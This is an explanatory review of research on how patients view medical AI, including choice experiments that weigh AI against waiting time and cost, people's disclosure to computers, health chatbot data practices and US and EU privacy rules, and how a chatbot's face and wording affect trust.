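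## Choice experiments that measure what patients will trade

Patients often think less of a doctor who uses AI, but they might still choose that doctor for an earlier appointment or a lower bill. Researchers use discrete choice experiments, also called conjoint studies, to estimate how much earlier or cheaper the appointment would have to be. People choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways at once, and researchers infer from their choices how much each difference matters to them. The earlier example of the woman in Utah used an invented value for each day of waiting, but a choice experiment can estimate that value from data.

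### From choices to weights

For *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2025), Pearce, Carter and colleagues asked 802 Australians aged 40 to 74 to imagine that the national screening programme was introducing AI. At present, two specialists read each scan and results take about two weeks.

Researchers first choose which features will vary and the levels each can take. Pearce and colleagues chose six: the AI's role, its accuracy, who owns it, how well its training data represent women, how the programme may use patients' data, and the wait for results (two days, one week or two weeks). Screening is free in Australia, so they used waiting time instead of a price.

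These levels combine into 1,296 possible programmes, too many for anyone to compare, so the researchers selected 32 pairs and showed each person eight of them, plus two extra pairs to check whether people were paying attention. Fast results sometimes came with AI alone and sometimes with two specialists, so the analysis could separate how much people liked speed from how much they disliked AI.

The model assumes that each option has a value, or utility, for the person choosing. Part of this value is a weighted sum of the features:

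**value = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …**

The rest comes from things the researchers can't observe, such as a past misdiagnosis, and the model treats it as random. People therefore usually choose the option with the higher weighted sum, but not always. Under a standard assumption about the random part, the logit formula gives the chance of choosing option A over option B:

**chance of A = exp(value of A) ÷ (exp(value of A) + exp(value of B))**

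Here exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The chance of choosing A is 50% if the two values are equal and 73% if A's value is higher by 1. A computer then finds the weights that best fit the choices people made. These are some of the weights from the Australian experiment.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| One specialist and one AI read the scan | −0.300 |
| AI triage: specialists skip scans that the AI rates as very low risk | −0.628 |
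| AI alone reads the scan | −1.153 |
| Each extra 1% of radiologists whom the AI outperforms | +0.022 |
| A profit-making international company owns the AI | −0.840 |
| Each extra day of waiting for results | −0.030 |

The first three weights are relative to two specialists who can both see the AI's results, and the ownership weight is relative to the Australian health department.

Suppose a woman can choose between two specialists with results in 14 days and one specialist plus an AI, with everything else the same. The two specialists are worth 14 × −0.030 = −0.42. If the AI option also takes 14 days, it is worth −0.30 − 0.42 = −0.72, and the formula gives a 43% chance that she chooses it. If its results come in 4 days, it is worth −0.30 − 0.12 = −0.42, and the chance is 50%.

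So a saving of 10 days makes up for the loss of one specialist. Dividing one weight by the other gives the same answer directly:

**days needed = weight of the feature ÷ weight of one day = −0.300 ÷ −0.030 = 10**

Willingness to pay is calculated the same way, using the weight of one dollar instead of one day. The next table uses the logit formula to show the chance of choosing each of the three roles for AI over two specialists with a 14-day wait.

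| Who reads the scan | Results in 14 days | In 4 days | In 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist and one AI | 43% | 50% | 51% |
| AI triage | 35% | 42% | 43% |
| AI alone | 24% | 30% | 31% |

By the paper's estimates, women would need results 21 days sooner to accept AI triage and 39 days sooner to accept AI alone. The present wait is 14 days, so faster results could not make up for either. Even if the AI outperformed every radiologist and gave results in two days, the weights predict that only 44% of women would choose AI alone over two specialists with a two-week wait and an AI that outperformed 75% of radiologists.

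However, few of the women had preferences close to the 39-day average. Pearce and colleagues found three groups with distinct preferences. For the 40% of women who cared most about accuracy, the weights imply that a saving of about 2 days would make up for having AI alone. For the 42% whom the researchers called "AI averse", the saving would need to be about 106 days. The remaining 18% disliked every role for AI, but their weights also imply that they preferred a less accurate AI, so the estimates for this group are hard to trust.

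The researchers also predicted how many women would stop attending screening. Among women who had been screened before, replacing one specialist with AI reduced predicted attendance by 5.3%. Introducing an AI that outperformed 62% of radiologists reduced it by 21.9%, compared with waiting for one that outperformed them all. The 62% came from earlier research on real systems, but participants in the experiment saw no level below 75%, so the 21.9% is an extrapolation.

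### Better software or a clinician in the room

The largest recent American experiment left out both time and money. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults between 11 December 2024 and 1 January 2025. Participants imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a medical facility where a booth photographed it and an AI gave an initial diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs of these visits, for a total of 36,000 visits.

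| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
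| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration | Not approved | +11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre | Not certified | +11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 |

The paper states that people were "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician, but the figure is in percentage points. People had to pick one visit from each pair, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. An 18.4-point difference therefore means that people chose visits with a clinician about 59% of the time and visits without one about 41% of the time, a relative increase of about 45%. In *The algorithm will see you now*, a University of Michigan press release, Wadley sums up the patients' view as "not without a doctor nearby", which is too strong given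 how often people chose a visit without a clinician.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most. That conclusion depends on their baseline, an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly use. If the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present does.

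Adding up the effects gives a similar result. An AI that outperforms specialists, with no clinician present, scores 32.5 points above the baseline. An AI as good as a general practitioner, with a clinician present, scores 37.5 points above it (19.1 + 18.4). So people would slightly prefer the weaker AI with a clinician, provided that a clinician's presence matters equally whatever the AI's performance. The experiment measured average effects and did not test this assumption.

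When researchers asked surgical patients directly in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, the patients also preferred lower-quality information from a human doctor to better information from an AI without a doctor.

Bracic and colleagues meant the clinician to represent a human in the loop, but they told participants only whether a clinician was "present during the visit". Some participants may have imagined a doctor checking the diagnosis, and others just someone to talk to about the rash. The 18.4 points may therefore reflect a wish for human contact as well as for oversight.

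People also reacted the same way to an AI trained on "disproportionately white, male, and wealthy" data as to one with no description of its training data. They may assume that undescribed data is similarly skewed, or the description may have meant little to them.

Official approval may matter more in other settings. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports a survey experiment in which regulatory approval of an AI device raised the odds that patients intended to use it by 73%. High performance raised the odds by 59% compared with low performance, and oversight by a professional raised them by 47%. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the three factors, but approval was clearly not far less important than performance, whereas it was for the rash.

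Bracic and colleagues' experiment shows that people want a clinician, but it did not test whether they would wait three weeks to see one. Every visit cost the same, and the descriptions did not mention waiting. The omission matters because the shortage of clinicians is a large part of the case for using AI. Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warned in the press release that clinicians won't always be available.

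### Putting a price on the doctor

A few years earlier, experiments in China had measured how much weight people gave to both time and money. For *Patients' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Applications Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis* (2021), Liu, Tsang and colleagues recruited 428 people through social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants could choose between two diagnostic services that differed in six ways, or choose neither.

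The table shows each feature's importance, which is the gap between the weights of its best and worst levels divided by the sum of the gaps for all six features. The paper gives the figures for accuracy and cost, and the others can be calculated from its weights.

| Feature | Range in the results | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% to 100% | 39% |
| Cost | ¥0 to ¥250 (about $38) | 22% |
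| Who diagnoses | Clinician, AI, or AI confirmed by a clinician | 17% |
| Wait to be seen | 0 to 80 minutes | 11% |
| Follow-up afterwards | Yes or no | 9% |
| Length of the diagnosis | 0 to 30 minutes | 2% |

Waiting seems unimportant partly because nobody had to wait long. The ranking depends on the ranges the researchers chose, as in Longoni and colleagues' fourth study.

Ratios of weights are more informative because they depend less directly on the range. People preferred a clinician to AI alone by 0.227. If each feature's weight changes evenly across its range, a modest advantage would be enough for AI to make up for this. It would have to cost about ¥68 ($10) less, be 6 percentage points more accurate, or save 70 minutes of waiting.

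The price of ¥68 is an average, because the same saving mattered more at some prices than at others. Cutting the bill from ¥100 to nothing added only 0.10 to an option's value, too little to make up for losing the clinician, while cutting it from ¥250 to ¥200 added 0.36, which was more than enough. A free machine clinician might therefore attract few patients from a cheap doctor but many from an expensive one.

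Diagnosis by AI alone was the least popular of the three methods. The abstract reports that 55.8% of respondents "opted for AI diagnosis", but that figure is the share of people who completed the questionnaire (428 of 767).

The most popular option was AI with a clinician's confirmation, which people valued at about ¥133 more than a clinician alone. The American and German-speaking patients, by contrast, were usually suspicious of a doctor who relied on AI, although here the clinician confirmed the AI's diagnosis. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expected two diagnosticians to be more accurate than one. But the questionnaire stated each option's accuracy separately, so anyone who thought this way did not fully believe the stated figure.

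People also preferred a 20-minute wait to none. The researchers similarly suggest that a longer diagnosis may seem more credible. If people take a short queue as a sign of a poor doctor, a faster service could lose some of their trust.

As in Australia, people differed widely around the average. Accuracy counted for more than half of the decision for 41% of respondents, but for only about 12% of it in the largest group (52%), where cost, the type of provider and waiting time each mattered more. *Preferences for attributes of an artificial intelligence-based risk assessment tool* (2024) reports a similar split among users of an AI tool that estimates the risk of HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, and calls the two groups "The Precisionists" and "The Economists".

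A companion paper, *Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Clinicians Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Liu, Tsang and colleagues, 2021), compared answers to the same questionnaire from October 2017 and August 2020. The 2020 respondents were older and better educated, so the researchers matched each of the 528 with someone from 2017 of similar age, sex and education.

The researchers concluded that the pandemic had not changed people's preferences. The importance of accuracy did stay about the same, at 39% in 2017 and 41% in 2020, and people in both years liked AI with a clinician best. But AI alone seems to have become less popular. In 2017, people showed no clear preference between AI alone and a clinician, but in 2020 they clearly preferred the clinician. By the paper's weights, AI alone had to be about 1 percentage point more accurate than a clinician to be equally attractive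 in 2017, and about 6 points more accurate in 2020.

Matching can't show why the results changed, because three years had passed and the people who clicked on the link in 2020 may have differed from those in 2017 in ways that age, sex and education don't capture. The paper's figures for willingness to pay don't help either, because they don't match its weights. It reports that people would pay an extra ¥13.99 in 2017 and ¥0.79 in 2020 for AI with a clinician, but the weights imply about ¥140 and ¥116.

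Newer research in China suggests that price matters at least as much to people who are ill. In *Preferences of Patients With Tuberculosis for AI-Assisted Remote Health Management* (2025), cost affected patients' choices more than any other feature, and a charge of only ¥25 made them markedly less likely to choose a service. Tuberculosis takes months to treat, so a small charge can add up. Patients still preferred physician-led care to AI alone.

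### Asking for the price directly

In *AI as Doctors*, Chan and Cutler (2026) registered an experiment to measure more directly what it would take for patients to switch from a doctor to AI for primary care. They plan to recruit 2,400 people online and find the price difference at which each person changes their choice.

For example, someone might first choose between a doctor's visit and an AI consultation that costs $40 less (an invented amount). If she chose the AI, the next question would offer a smaller saving, and if she chose the doctor, it would offer a larger one. The questions would continue until they narrowed down the saving at which she would switch. The starting price is random because people who see a whole list of prices may pick one near the middle.

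The experiment varies several things that patients might want in return for giving up the doctor, or might be unwilling to give up:

- how long they would wait for the AI and for the doctor
- who is legally liable if the AI makes a mistake
- whether the AI can prescribe medicines
- whether the AI scores above average or in the top 10% on US medical licensing exams
- whether the alternative is the patient's usual doctor or a new one

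Including liability in these experiments is useful because if people demand much less compensation when somebody is liable for the AI's errors, a change in the law could make them more willing to use it, even with the same software. Comparing the usual doctor with a new one would also help separate attachment to a particular doctor from a general preference for humans.

The design has 48 versions with about 50 people in each, so it will measure the average effect of each feature better than the effect of a particular combination. Exam results are an imperfect guide to how well an AI would diagnose a real patient. Chan and Cutler planned to finish collecting data by the end of July 2026 but had published no results by early December.

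### How the list of features shapes the answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies that used choice experiments. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 medical uses they examined, though a feature could only come first if the study included it.

The review classified 17 of the 21 studies that surveyed patients or the public as including cost, response time or both. None of these 17 found that responsibility or governance mattered most, but three of the other four did. This may be because the researchers who left out convenience were more interested in ethics and described it more vividly. Still, people may well care less about who is responsible when they also have to consider cost. Bracic and colleagues' experiment also left out cost and response time.

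Leaving out accuracy can have the opposite effect. *Caregiver Preferences for AI-Supported Telemedicine in Pediatric Palliative Care* (2026) compared waiting time, the type of support and the number of hospital visits saved. Waiting time accounted for about 60% of caregivers' decisions. The study's model predicted that 97.5% would use an AI-supported service that replied within 6 hours, but only 55.0% if the reply took 48 hours. Replacing the AI with doctors and nurses made almost no difference (97.4%).

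These caregivers look after seriously ill children, so a slow reply may matter more to them than to someone with a rash. But they also weren't told that one service might give worse advice than another. Waiting time also mattered most in *A determination of patient preferences for China online outpatient follow-up clinics* (2025), which did not involve AI or include accuracy among its six features.

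Experiments that include accuracy usually present it as a known fact. A patient who opens a chatbot isn't told that it is 90% accurate or better than a specialist, so she has to guess from the company's reputation, a friend's experience or how confident the answer sounds. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that clinics rarely give patients such information. Accuracy could therefore matter much less in practice than in an experiment, because patients can see the price and the waiting time but not the error rate.

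The illness matters too. A rash carries only moderate risk, the women in the Australian experiment were considering a routine check, and Liu and colleagues did not specify an illness. People might pay much more for a doctor if they suspected cancer. *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China*, a survey from October and November 2025, covered chronic disease, acute illness, cancer and sexually transmitted infections separately, and let people reject both services. *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations* presented 713 adults in Hong Kong with situations of differing risk. Both included accuracy, waiting time and cost, so they can show whether people want more in return for giving up a doctor when the danger is greater.

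All these choices were hypothetical, and when Pearce and colleagues repeated one of their questions, 26% of women gave a different answer. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that choice experiments can predict more than 93% of choices, but none of the studies they reviewed compared questionnaire answers with what people did when a machine clinician was really available. Estimates such as 10 days or ¥68 are therefore better for comparing features than for predicting how many patients will switch.

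## What patients will tell a machine, and what happens to the data

Patients give information about themselves to get care, and they may give it more readily to a machine, because people sometimes tell a computer things they would hide from a person. But a company can store what patients type for years, and patients seldom know what it has kept.

### Telling a computer

In 1998, Turner, Ku and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,690 young men in a US national survey. They randomly assigned the men to answer on paper or on a computer that played the questions aloud. Reports of sex with a man, injecting drugs, and sex with someone who injected drugs were at least three times as common on the computer. However, both groups filled in their own answers, so the experiment did not compare a computer with a human interviewer.

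*Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* (2009) compared what people told a computer with what they told an interviewer. At a clinic near Mombasa, Kenya, 398 people recruited for an HIV trial answered the same questions both ways. Among the men, 10.8% told the computer they had injected drugs, but only 2.3% told the interviewer.

Some of the extra reports may have been mistakes. About half of the women told the computer they had paid for sex, compared with 5.8% who told the interviewer. Many of these women were sex workers, so some probably misread a question about paying as one about being paid. People were also less likely to tell the computer about the behaviours that qualified them for the trial, perhaps because some had exaggerated these to the interviewer to get in.

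In *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes* (2022), Phoo, Lobo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. In 10 of 14 comparisons, people were more likely to report having several sexual partners to a computer than to an interviewer, and in two they were less likely. Only three studies checked answers against biological evidence of recent sex, and their results were mixed.

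The effect can also be small. In *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics*, a randomised trial in rural South Africa, answering alone raised reports of the most stigmatised behaviours by about 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 45% because few people reported them at all. Skipped questions became more common by a similar amount. Pupils in *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* reported more drug use, sex and crime on paper than on school computers. Those who sat very close to their classmates reported the least, which suggests that a computer helps only if it gives people privacy.

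### Less fear of judgement

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested why people open up to machines. Participants talked to an animated interviewer, who asked about symptoms such as poor sleep. The researchers told some participants that software controlled her, and others that a colleague was watching from another room and choosing her replies. They separately varied whether software or a hidden person actually controlled her.

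People who believed they were talking to software reported less fear of being judged and made less effort to look good. Whether a person or software actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either result. One participant who expected an audience complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.4. The researchers excluded people who did not believe what they had been told about the interviewer, along with some failed sessions, so most of the results cover only 145 of the 239 people recruited. They also measured how people felt about disclosing, rather than how much they disclosed. But according to the University of Southern California, where the team worked, a companion paper by Lucas and colleagues found that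 people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was listening.

The human listener in this experiment was a stranger in another room, and patients may fear judgement less from a doctor they know. The benefit may also fade. Gratch and colleagues mention an earlier study in which, over time, people who talked to an animated character tried harder to make a good impression, while people who used a text-based system tried less hard.

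Besides fearing judgement, people may prefer a machine because they don't want to bother anyone. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of software that encourages healthy habits, one participant shared things that they "wouldn't want to bother" friends with. People may hold back from a doctor for the same reason, particularly if the doctor seems busy.

Some people talk more freely when they think the listener is human. *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) examined what people tell a chatbot they believe is human. These people disclosed more and felt better supported, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. So a listener may inhibit people by judging them but also encourage them by seeming to care. Fear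 of judgment probably matters more when people talk about injecting drugs, and apparent care when they talk about grief, but these studies did not test this.

Because people responded to who they believed was in control, not who actually was, a patient can feel unobserved even when someone is watching. A review that Gratch and colleagues cite attributed people's openness to computers partly to "an illusion of privacy", as if their answers disappeared into the machine.

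### When the machine remembers

In *Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how patients react when an online doctor remembers their earlier answers. The researchers, from Penn State and UC Santa Barbara, had 212 people chat twice, about ten days apart, with "Dr. Alex" about their risk of COVID-19. They introduced Dr. Alex as a human doctor, an AI, or a human assisted by AI, but it was always a scripted bot. At the second visit, Dr. Alex either greeted patients by name and recalled, for example, that they did not have heart disease, or asked for this information again.

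Patients seemed less willing to follow an AI doctor's advice when it remembered them, and they found it more intrusive, even though a good memory might be expected to reduce uniqueness neglect. When the doctor was supposedly human, with or without AI, patients who were remembered seemed more willing to follow the advice and found the doctor less intrusive.

This result is uncertain, because differences this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the type of doctor made no difference. Of the 69 people assigned to the human doctor, 54 thought they had been talking to an AI, so the researchers regrouped participants by what they believed. This made the result for following advice clearer, but the result for intrusiveness mostly disappeared. The new groups were also no longer randomly assigned, and people who mistook a script for a human may differ from everyone else. UC Santa Barbara's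 press release, *Paging Doctor Robot?*, presents the findings with more confidence than these numbers justify.

If the effect is real, contextual integrity does not easily explain it, because patients had given the information to the same "doctor" for the same purpose. Perhaps the recall reminded them that a machine was keeping a file on them.

*When an AI Doctor Gets Personal* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that control over the record of a visit matters to patients. According to Penn State's *Personal info and privacy control may be key to better visits*, 382 people had two online visits about two weeks apart. They were more satisfied with an AI doctor that recalled social details, such as their job or hobbies, but only if they could choose at the end whether to save the visit to the platform. Patients could feel close to the human doctor even if he recalled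 nothing about them. The choice about saving the visit came after the AI had used the details, so even limited, late control may lead patients to welcome an AI that remembers them.

### What people say they would disclose

When asked directly, most people say they would tell a doctor more than a chatbot. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, surveyed 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in 2022, when few people had used a capable chatbot. Each person read 12 stories, one for each combination of three providers (a doctor, a doctor with AI, and a chatbot) and four specialties. The doctor without AI ranked first on every measure, and the chatbot ranked last.

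The table shows partial eta squared, a measure of effect size. It is the share of the variation in answers that each factor accounts for, after excluding variation due to the other factor and to general differences between people.

| What people rated | Type of provider | Medical specialty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 44% | 5% |
| Feeling that their privacy was invaded | 29% | 0.5% |
| Willingness to disclose information | 33% | 3% |
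| Willingness to follow the treatment | 33% | 3% |

These effects of provider type are very large, partly because everyone saw all three types and could easily compare them. People may also have given much the same answer to different questions. In the study's statistical model, trust, distrust and privacy invasion together explained 99% of the variation in willingness to disclose, which is implausibly high if the questions measured separate things.

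People were least willing to disclose information in psychiatry, and their willingness fell most with a doctor who used AI. Such a doctor may offer neither the privacy of a machine nor a person's full attention.

This seems to contradict the finding that people tell computers more about stigmatised behaviour. But people who answer a survey about drug use get no treatment based on their answers, so fear of judgement can easily determine how honest they are. A patient also wants someone competent to act on the information. Riedl and colleagues also asked about health information in general, most of which is not embarrassing.

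In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied what might make people willing to share personal information with a chatbot. In September 2025, 1,388 Dutch adults imagined having a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder, seeing a doctor or psychologist, and then either asking a chatbot questions or sending it a photograph of the clinician's letter to summarise. Their average willingness to share personal information was 2.61 out of 5.

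Willingness to disclose was more closely related to perceived benefits than to perceived risks. People who rated the benefits one standard deviation higher were 0.46 standard deviations more willing to disclose, while people who rated the risks one standard deviation higher were 0.18 standard deviations less willing. But the risk score averaged ten different risks, and people who worry about bad advice may not worry about leaks. A score for privacy risks alone might have predicted willingness better.

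Whether a condition was sensitive made little difference. People were slightly less willing to use a chatbot for sensitive conditions (2.75 compared with 2.83), but no less willing to disclose. In every story, however, the patient had already told a clinician about the problem, so using a chatbot could not spare them the embarrassment of doing so.

### What the companies keep

People who confide in a health chatbot may find it hard to learn what happens to their data. In *Can I Trust This Chatbot?* (2025), Yener, Chen and colleagues opened accounts on 12 popular health chatbot apps in the United States and used each for at least 20 minutes. Only six showed a privacy policy at sign-up, and only two let users refuse data sharing at that point. Three let users download their health information. Eleven of the apps gave reasons for collecting data in their privacy policies, but only five specified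 how long they kept the data, and none clearly explained what would happen after a data breach.

An audit like this covers only what a user can see, so it can miss undisclosed encryption or data sharing with companies that an app's policy does not name.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) covers 1,057 of the full ChatGPT histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated for research in February 2026. The researchers used another language model to sort the 179,057 conversations in these histories. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information, though much of it was mild, such as the user's age in a question about exercise.

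ChatGPT also saved short notes about users in its memory to use in later chats. One recorded that a user was being treated for opioid addiction. The researchers found 7,051 notes and judged that users had asked for fewer than 5% of them. They counted a note as requested only if they found a phrase such as "remember this", so they may have missed some indirect requests, but probably too few to change the finding that ChatGPT saved most notes without being asked.

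OpenAI's help pages for ChatGPT had told users that they controlled what it remembered. The pages also disclosed that ChatGPT might save details without being asked. But they said OpenAI had trained it not to save sensitive information unprompted, which is harder to reconcile with the notes about addiction and depression.

Zaman and Hoque argue that the memory turned passing symptoms into permanent diagnoses. They give examples, but their counts suggest this was not typical.

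| Type of health information | Share of chats with health information | Share of memory notes with health information |
|---|---|---|
| Age, job or other background | about 40% | 62% |
| Diet, exercise and other habits | about 25% | 17% |
| Symptoms | 16% | 4% |
| Stigmatised conditions | 8% | 5% |

Symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share of the notes than of the chats. It is unclear how many notes concerned health. The paper reports 41%, but it also gives 82% of the notes its lowest risk score, which, under its scoring guide, is only for text without personal health information.

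Even a few such notes could do harm if someone else got into the account, for example on a shared family phone. But the study measured what ChatGPT stored and did not look for misuse. People who donate their chat histories may also be less guarded than most.

The findings apply to an older version of OpenAI's memory feature. By September 2026, the company had made a summary the default instead, and users cannot see the individual notes unless they switch back to the older version. That may make it harder for patients to check what the system has kept.

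### Which rules apply

In the United States, legal protection for health information depends largely on who holds it. HIPAA, the main federal medical privacy law, covers clinics, insurers and companies that handle records for them. It generally does not cover chatbots that people use on their own.

| Rule | Clinic | Consumer health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (US) | Applies | Usually does not apply, unless the company runs the chatbot for a clinic or insurer |
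| Health Breach Notification Rule (US) | Does not apply, because HIPAA has its own rule on breaches | Typically applies |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Mostly exempts patient records | Applies to larger companies that serve Californians |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Applies | Applies if the service is offered to people in the EU |

When a patient uploads a blood test from her clinic to a chatbot, HIPAA still protects the clinic's copy but usually doesn't protect the chatbot's. Many people in KFF's poll had uploaded such records.

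The Health Breach Notification Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, requires companies to tell users if someone gets their health data without permission, so it helps only after a breach. The California law lets people ask to see and delete their data. The EU regulation goes further and gives health data special protection wherever they are held, so a company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use them.

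Users could learn little of this from the apps that Yener and colleagues examined. Only one included a statement that it followed HIPAA, and five did not mention the EU regulation. The researchers used the apps only from the United States, so they could not tell whether Europeans get better terms.

### Why worried people share anyway

There are at least four explanations of the privacy paradox, and each implies a different way to reduce sharing.

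| Explanation | What should reduce sharing |
|---|---|
| A real trade: people think the help is worth the risk | Less useful help, or a greater risk |
| Ignorance: people do not know where their data go | Clear information about where they go |
| Resignation: people think they have no control anyway | A control that visibly works |
| Immediate benefit: help today outweighs a distant harm | A pause before sharing, or a choice made in advance |

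A real trade and a bias towards immediate benefits can look identical in a survey. To use invented numbers, suppose a woman values an answer about her test result at 10 points and expects 15 points of eventual harm from uploading it, but counts anything in the future at only 60% of its value. Tonight, the benefit is worth 10 and the harm 15 × 0.6 = 9, so she uploads the result. If a pollster asks whether she would upload it next month, the benefit is also in the future and worth only 10 × 0.6 = 6, while the harm is still 9, so she says no. If she were making a real trade, she would make the same choice both times.

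Beets and colleagues' results fit both explanations. People who saw more benefit were more willing to disclose, as the privacy calculus predicts. The researchers suggest that risks counted for less because harm often comes later, but they did not test this by varying when the harm would happen. In KFF's poll, most people who had uploaded their information were mildly worried, which slightly favours the explanation that people really are trading privacy for benefits.

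There is good evidence that people don't know where their data goes. Zaman and Hoque cite research in which most users wrongly assumed that what they typed stayed within one chat. But this does not show that they would stop disclosing information if they knew. In the Dutch study, people who rated their own understanding of AI more highly were slightly more willing to disclose. That is evidence against ignorance being the only reason people disclose, although people who rate their understanding highly may not know much about data storage.

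Most of the apps in the 2025 audit offered no way to refuse data sharing at the start, so users could reasonably become resigned to it. Yet people in the Penn State follow-up responded to a choice about saving their visit, and fully resigned people would presumably have ignored it. That study measured satisfaction, however, and people can like having a choice without changing what they share.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change one thing at a time while patients decide whether to upload a real test result. They could tell one group exactly what the company will keep, give another a button that deletes the file after the answer, and ask a third to decide a day ahead. If only the first group uploaded less than people who saw the ordinary screen, the most likely explanation would be that patients share because they don't know what the company keeps. This matters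 for regulation because Utah's requirement that Doctronic explain its use of data beforehand should mainly help patients who would otherwise not know. The state's ban on selling the data protects patients whatever their reason for sharing.

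## How a machine's face, voice and body affect trust

Patients usually meet a machine clinician before they have any evidence of how well it performs, so at first they can judge it only by its name, its manner and perhaps its face. Designers can make these features more human, which is called anthropomorphism, though the word also means seeing human qualities in a machine. Two well-known theories differ on how human the features should be.

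### Social actors and the uncanny valley

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know a computer is not a person. In one experiment they describe, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than on a different one, as if to be polite. If patients treat a medical robot the same way, they should give one that greets and thanks them some of the trust they would give a courteous nurse.

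In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that people warm to a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it is almost but not quite human and they suddenly find it repellent. He called this the uncanny valley. One of his examples was an artificial hand that looks real but feels cold when someone shakes it. On this view, patients would accept a robot nurse with a plastic face but reject a nearly perfect android, however skilful it is.

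The two theories conflict only over machines that look almost human. Most machines that patients meet now, such as text chatbots, cartoon nurses and robots with a screen for a face, fall well short of the uncanny valley, so both theories predict that a few more human features should increase trust.

In The Conversation, a researcher described testing different faces on a companion robot 40 centimetres tall. People generally trusted smiling faces more than angry or distorted ones. They wanted the robot to have eyes and a mouth, but 86% disliked a version with human eyes. That dislike fits Mori's uncanny valley theory, though human eyes may simply look wrong on a small plastic robot. People can also dislike a robot's looks without doubting its medical advice.

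### A chatbot's face and its manners

In *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism, Social Presence*, Li, Luximon and Zhang (2023) compared the effects of a chatbot's looks and way of talking. In May 2022, they showed 103 people in China six videos of about a minute each. In each video, a patient described a mild symptom, such as a cough or a rash, to a chatbot that would then choose a suitable doctor.

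The chatbot had an animated cartoon face that smiled and winked, a still portrait, or no picture. With each of these, it spoke in either a human-like or a machine-like way. The human-like chatbot called itself Xiaoling, greeted the patient and said thank you. The machine-like one was a "service assistant" that used words such as "start" and "quit".

Participants rated three perceptions of each chatbot from 1 to 7:

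- **Mindful anthropomorphism** is consciously judging that a machine is like a person, for example that it seems natural, conscious or lifelike.
- **Mindless anthropomorphism** is responding to a machine as if it were a person without making that judgment. The researchers measured it by asking whether the chatbot was likable, sociable and friendly.
- **Social presence** is the sense of being with someone, including a feeling of warmth or human touch.

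| Version of the chatbot | Mindful anthropomorphism | Mindless anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Animated face | 4.57 | 5.39 |
| Still portrait | 4.27 | 5.01 |
| No picture | 4.04 | 4.85 |
| Human-like wording | 4.83 | 5.60 |
| Machine-like wording | 3.76 | 4.57 |

Changing the wording had about twice the effect of adding an animated face. Social presence followed the same pattern, although the paper gives two conflicting sets of averages for it.

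Today's chatbots already greet people and write in full sentences, so the three versions with human-like wording are now the most relevant. In these versions, a still portrait made no difference to how friendly the chatbot seemed (5.49, compared with 5.50 without a picture), but the animated face raised the rating to 5.81.

The researchers then estimated how these perceptions relate to trust, privacy concern and willingness to disclose information. In the next table, a coefficient of 0.4 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the first rating scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on the second, holding constant the other ratings that the model links to the second.

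| First rating | Second rating | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless anthropomorphism | Trust | 0.405 |
| Social presence | Trust | 0.265 |
| Mindful anthropomorphism | Trust | 0.044 (not significant) |
| Social presence | Privacy concern | −0.375 |
| Mindful anthropomorphism | Privacy concern | −0.112 |
| Mindless anthropomorphism | Privacy concern | 0.105 (not significant) |
| Privacy concern | Trust | −0.273 |
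| Trust | Willingness to disclose | 0.675 |
| Privacy concern | Willingness to disclose | −0.012 (not significant) |

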